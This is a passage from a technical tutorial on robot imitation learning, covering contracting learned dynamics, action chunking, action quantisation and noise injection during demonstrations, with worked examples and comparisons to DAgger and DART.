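Another approach is to build contraction into the model learned from the demonstrations. *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* (Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues, 2024) fits a model dx/dt = f(x) to recorded positions and velocities. Here x is the pose of the robot's hand, and f(x) is the velocity at which the hand should move. If f is contracting, the hand should return to a similar motion after someone pushes it off the demonstrated path.

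Their network outputs a matrix J(x), and the model uses

Ĵ(x) = −(J(x)ᵀJ(x) + εI),

which has only negative eigenvalues for every setting of the weights. To get a velocity, the model starts from a learned velocity v₀ at a reference point x₀ and integrates Ĵ along the straight line from x₀ to x. Training needs no constraints.

The claim that f then contracts for every weight setting is wrong in more than one dimension. It requires Ĵ to be the Jacobian of f, but an arbitrary matrix field may not be the Jacobian of any function, because its integral can depend on the path, as it can for feedback gains. For example, if Ĵ = −diag(1 + x₂², 1) and x₀ and v₀ are both zero, integration gives f = (−x₁(1 + x₂²/3), −x₂). At the state (6, 1), the Jacobian of this f has rows (−4/3, −4) and (0, −1), and its symmetric part has an eigenvalue of +0.84. Neighbouring trajectories can therefore separate there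 in Euclidean distance, the distance used in the claim.

#### A model built around its goal

Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics*, write the model as f(x) = A(x)(x − x*), where x* is the goal and

A(x) = −P(x)ᵀP(x) + Q(x) − Q(x)ᵀ − αI.

Two networks compute P and Q. The part Q − Qᵀ rotates the state around the goal x* without changing its distance from x*, and the other terms pull the state inwards. The distance therefore shrinks at a rate of at least α for any network weights. The proof needs no integration and does not treat A as a Jacobian.

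Convergence to the goal is weaker than contraction. Jaffe and colleagues get contraction from a theorem that constructs a metric on any closed, bounded region around x*. They call the result global contraction, but the theorem does not supply metric bounds over the whole space. The spiral example of Rüffer and colleagues has the form above with P = 0 and α = 1, and its constants get worse as the region grows. A user can rely on global convergence to the goal and on contraction within a bounded region, but the model does not provide the contraction rate.

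The form also excludes some contracting systems. Jaffe and colleagues give the example of the two-state loop used throughout these sections, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂. Its distance from the goal can rise before it falls, which cannot happen in the model. In the coordinates (x₁, 4x₂) the distance only falls, so the model can represent the loop. Jaffe and colleagues therefore train an invertible change of coordinates together with the dynamics. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues also change coordinates, but they compress high-dimensional data to fewer variables. Even if the compressed model contracts, the guarantee covers only the states that the decoder can produce.

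The table gives the average distance between learned and demonstrated paths over ten runs. The Euclideanizing flow is an earlier stable model that also uses a learned change of coordinates.

| Data and number of variables | Jaffe and colleagues | Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues | Euclideanizing flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, 2 | 0.12 ± 0.11 | 0.59 ± 0.61 | 1.05 ± 0.25 |
| Handwriting, 8 | 1.52 ± 0.61 | 5.04 ± 0.77 | 2.66 ± 0.63 |
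| Pendulum, 4 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 1.35 ± 2.26 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| Pendulum, 16 | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 1.65 ± 0.31 | 0.45 ± 0.01 |

The measure matches each point to the nearest point on the other path, so it ignores timing. Jaffe and colleagues also trained the competing model with a different procedure from the original, which had not worked in their implementation.

#### A contracting plan and a contracting robot

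These guarantees cover the equation dx/dt = f(x), in which the hand moves at exactly the commanded velocity. A physical arm can't always do this because it has inertia, delays and motor limits. *Learning from Demonstration with Implicit Nonlinear Dynamics Models* (2024) uses a network to predict target positions and notes that a low-level controller has to move the arm to them.

Delay alone can destroy the guarantee. Suppose the plan commands the velocity −10x, which contracts at rate 10 without delay, but the robot carries out each command 0.2 seconds late. The motion then follows dx/dt = −10x(t − 0.2). This equation is unstable because the product of gain and delay, 2, exceeds π/2, so the robot oscillates with growing amplitude.

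One way to avoid this is to run the plan on its own simulated position and have the controller track the result. The plan then stays stable whatever the arm does, but it no longer reacts when someone pushes the arm, and the tracking controller needs its own stability proof. If the plan keeps using the measured position, the stability proof has to cover the plan, controller and arm as one closed loop.

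### Executing several actions before looking again

Action chunking predicts several actions from one observation and executes them without observing the state in between. Feedback can compound errors when a learner's corrections are wrong, although control engineers usually distrust running without it. If the plant is exponentially incrementally ISS, deviations shrink without correction while the robot executes a chunk.

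#### How long a chunk must be

Suppose two runs of the same chunked policy are a distance d apart at the start of a chunk of ℓ actions. Under identical actions, the plant would reduce the gap to at most Cρ^ℓ d by the end. The actions differ, though, because the policy predicted them from different states. Zhang and colleagues treat a chunk as the list of actions that a policy would take while controlling an internal model of the plant. Let that imagined loop be stable with the same constants, and let the policy's output change by at most L per unit of state. The actions that the two runs take i steps into the chunk then differ by at most LCρ^i d. Adding up the effects of these differences on the real plant gives a final gap of at most

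(Cρ^ℓ + LC²ℓρ^(ℓ−1)) d.

The factor in brackets falls below 1 once ℓ is large enough. For L = 1, C = 2 and ρ = 0.8, this takes 21 actions, and doubling C to 4 raises the number only to 29. In general, Zhang and colleagues require

ℓ > log(polynomial in L and C)/log(1/ρ),

so the length grows only logarithmically with the constants. If the chunks are long enough, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the on-expert error, and the constant does not depend on the horizon.

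The internal model can be wrong, as the two-variable example shows. Suppose the real plant is system 1, but the learner uses the policy u₁ = −0.375x₂, u₂ = 0 with system 2 as its internal model. The policy is stable on system 2 and exactly reproduces the demonstrations on the x₂ axis. But if the learner observes the state at every step, the real loop multiplies a deviation in x₁ by 1.25 per step, or by about 36 over 16 steps.

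When actions are executed in chunks, a deviation in x₁ alone produces only zero actions, because x₂ stays at zero in the internal model, and the real plant then settles without interference. A chunk of ℓ actions multiplies the deviation in x₁ by 0.875^(ℓ−1)(0.875 + 0.375ℓ). This factor is 1.39 for ten actions and 0.93 for 16, so the loop is stable with chunks of at least 16 actions.

Predicting a chunk but executing only its first action does not help. The learner in this example would then apply u₁ = −0.375x₂ at every step, and the factor of 1.25 would return. The length condition therefore applies to the number of actions the robot executes before it observes the state again.

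#### Hanging a tool

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a robomimic benchmark task in which a simulated arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. They trained a deterministic expert that observes the full state, then used its runs as demonstrations. This setup rules out two common explanations of why chunking works, namely hidden information and experts who solve the task in several ways.

They trained networks with different prediction lengths on 100 demonstrations and varied how many of the predicted actions the arm executed. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the prediction length had a smaller effect. The policy output position commands for the hand, and a low-level controller tracked them, so the plant was approximately stable.

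HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, has no such controller to stabilise its body, and chunking made performance much worse. The theory predicts this because an unstable plant amplifies deviations during each chunk. Even in a stable plant, a robot executing a long chunk cannot respond to a moved object until the chunk ends.

An ordinary network that outputs a list of actions has no explicit internal model, so an engineer cannot easily check that the imagined loop is stable. Zhang and colleagues assume that it is stable for the policies they analyse, and they suggest enforcing this stability in further work.

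### Rounding actions to discrete values

A stable plant also limits the harm from quantised actions. Cao and Xie use a probabilistic form of incremental ISS, which requires the gap between two runs with the same random shocks to stay below a function of the past differences between their actions. A local version allows exceptions with a small probability and applies only while the action differences are below a set size. Because the definition compares the actions applied in the two runs, rather than the actions of two policies in the same state, it concerns the stability of the plant along the expert's trajectories.

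Their main bound covers experts that choose actions at random. It assumes that the gap satisfies an exponential bound and that the policies are continuous in a strong sense: when two states are close, their action distributions must overlap almost completely. Suppose the reward per step lies between 0 and 1. After n demonstrations, the learner's expected total reward over H steps then falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times

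H√(log|Π|/n) + H²ε_q,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and ε_q is the quantisation error. More data reduces only the first term. With ε_q = 0.01 and H = 100, the second term is 100 before the constant, which is already the largest possible shortfall. The bound rules out exponential growth, but it promises nothing useful at this resolution.

#### Bins and learned codebooks

A deterministic expert cannot satisfy the continuity condition unless its action is locally constant, because two different actions do not overlap, however close they are. Cao and Xie therefore relax the condition to ignore small differences, and equal-width bins then satisfy it. If the plant turns action differences of size s into state gaps of at most Gs, the H² term disappears when the expert's slope is sufficiently far below 1/G. A rounding error then changes the state so little that the expert's response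 is smaller than the original error. For the plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), G is 2, so the slope must be below 0.5 by some margin.

Learned codebooks can fail even with unlimited data. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth deterministic expert and a codebook whose average error on the expert's actions is tiny. When the expert runs with its actions rounded to this codebook, it still loses a fixed amount of reward per step, because the small errors lead to states where the codebook is inaccurate. Cao and Xie therefore recommend bins, particularly for deterministic experts.

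Their other remedy resembles executing one very long chunk. The learner fits a model of how the state responds to quantised actions, simulates a whole run from the initial state, and executes the simulated actions without observing the real state again. This reduces the quantisation term from H²ε_q to Hε_q, or from 100 to 1 in the example. The reduced term matches Cao and Xie's lower bound up to a constant, and the method does not require smooth policies. But the model must be accurate over the whole run, and they suggest that shorter segments may be more practical.

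### Adding noise while the expert is in control

When the plant is unstable without feedback, chunking fails and clean recordings are not enough for any algorithm in general. Zhang and colleagues change the recordings instead. They assume that the expert's loop is exponentially incrementally ISS and that the dynamics and policies are smooth. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record a share α of the runs with the expert in control as usual.
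2. In the remaining runs, add a random vector of length at most σ to each expert action before the plant receives it.
3. In these noisy runs, record the action that the expert chose, without the noise.
4. Train a policy on all the runs together by ordinary behaviour cloning.

The noise pushes the state off the usual path, and the recordings show how the expert brings it back. In the two-variable example, noise in u₁ makes x₁ nonzero, and the expert's next action shows whether the expert multiplies x₁ by −1.25 or 0.9375.

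The third step matters because a learner that copies the noisy actions also has to fit the noise. On HalfCheetah, a noise level of σ = 1 changed each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. At this level, training on the noisy actions failed badly, while training on the clean ones improved performance. With a human operator, the recording system can store the command before it adds the noise.

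#### Why the noise explores the right directions

Near the expert's path, the loop is approximately linear, and a deviation δ develops as

δ(t+1) = (A + BK)δ(t) + Be(t),

where A and B are the derivatives of the dynamics with respect to state and action, K is the derivative of the expert's policy, and e is an action error. If e is random noise that is equally strong in every direction, the covariance of δ is proportional to a matrix called the controllability Gramian. Its large eigenvalues mark the directions in which noise spreads the state furthest.

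A learner's own errors also enter through the actions, so they push the state mainly in these same directions. In the continuous two-state loop from earlier, a constant action error displaces the state along (4, 1), and white noise spreads it about four times as far in nearly that direction as at right angles to it. The noisy runs therefore contain the most information about the expert's response in the directions where the learner will need it most.

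Directions in which noise barely moves the state matter little, because the learner's errors barely move it in those directions either. Curvature in the dynamics can also push the state in those directions, but for small deviations this effect is proportional to the squared deviation. The method therefore does not require recordings that cover every direction or a system that the actions can steer to every state.

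#### Why some runs should stay clean

Noise also shifts the average path when the loop is nonlinear. In the loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + x(t)² + e(t), the state stays at 0 without noise. If e is +0.05 or −0.05 at random, the state stays between −0.09 and 0.14. The squared term is never negative, so it raises the average state to about 0.007. Halving the noise cuts this shift to about a quarter.

A learner trained only on noisy runs may therefore have little data on the path it should follow. Zhang and colleagues construct two policies that could be told apart from a single clean run. Any algorithm given only noisy runs has a squared trajectory error of at least a constant times D²σ⁴ on one of them, where D limits how sharply the policies curve. This holds with high probability when there are many action variables and not too many runs. Lower noise would reduce the drift but also provide less information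 about the expert's corrections.

Clean runs remove this conflict. With half the runs clean, and σ below a limit set by the smoothness of the system, the squared trajectory error is at most a constant times

(T/σ²) × the squared action error on the mixed recordings.

Within that limit, more noise improves the bound, which grows only linearly with the horizon. If rare large errors don't dominate the learner's total error, a sharper bound does not depend on the horizon once the error on the mixed recordings is small enough.

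Adding noise on a real machine can be dangerous, but the tube calculation still applies because the noise is an action error of at most σ in the expert's loop. If the expert were the certified quadrotor controller from earlier, σ would have to stay below 0.0055 in level flight. An experimenter without a certificate has to start with little noise and increase it gradually.

#### Comparisons with DAgger and DART

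DAgger needs an expert who can label the states the learner reaches, and DART repeatedly adjusts its noise to resemble the learner's errors. Noise injection collects all its data before training starts. On HalfCheetah, it performed about as well as DAgger or DART when the noise was large enough. With σ = 0.5, the share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

On Humanoid, a simulated walking body, noise injection reliably improved performance, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DAgger's poor early policies, which lead to unhelpful states, and to overly aggressive noise shaping in DART. Their plot omits error bars for Humanoid, so how consistent the advantage was is unclear. Noise injection also helped on the stable tool-hanging task with only 50 demonstrations, so it can supplement chunking.

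### Choosing a remedy

The choice of remedy depends first on whether the engineer knows the dynamics. With a reliable model, the best option is to train a policy and verify its closed loop, because a certificate gives an explicit bound on the action errors the system can tolerate, which the other remedies do not. If the expert is a program, matching its first derivative during training makes verification more likely to succeed. If verification fails, the engineer can still use the model to design a stabilising controller that runs beneath the learned policy.

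An engineer without a model of the plant should test whether it is stable by replaying one recorded list of actions from several slightly different starting states. If the trajectories separate and stay apart, the plant does not meet the condition for chunking. If they approach each other, chunking is worth trying, although a few replays cannot prove stability everywhere. The engineer can then increase the number of actions executed per chunk until the success rate stops improving. If the policy needs discrete actions, the bins should have equal width.

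For an unstable plant, the engineer needs new information about how the expert corrects errors. Noise injection provides it if the expert can control the machine safely under noise, and derivatives provide it if the expert is a program. If neither is possible, adding a low-level controller may stabilize the plant. A policy that used to command torques would then command positions, and the engineer would have to convert the demonstrations to position commands before training on them.
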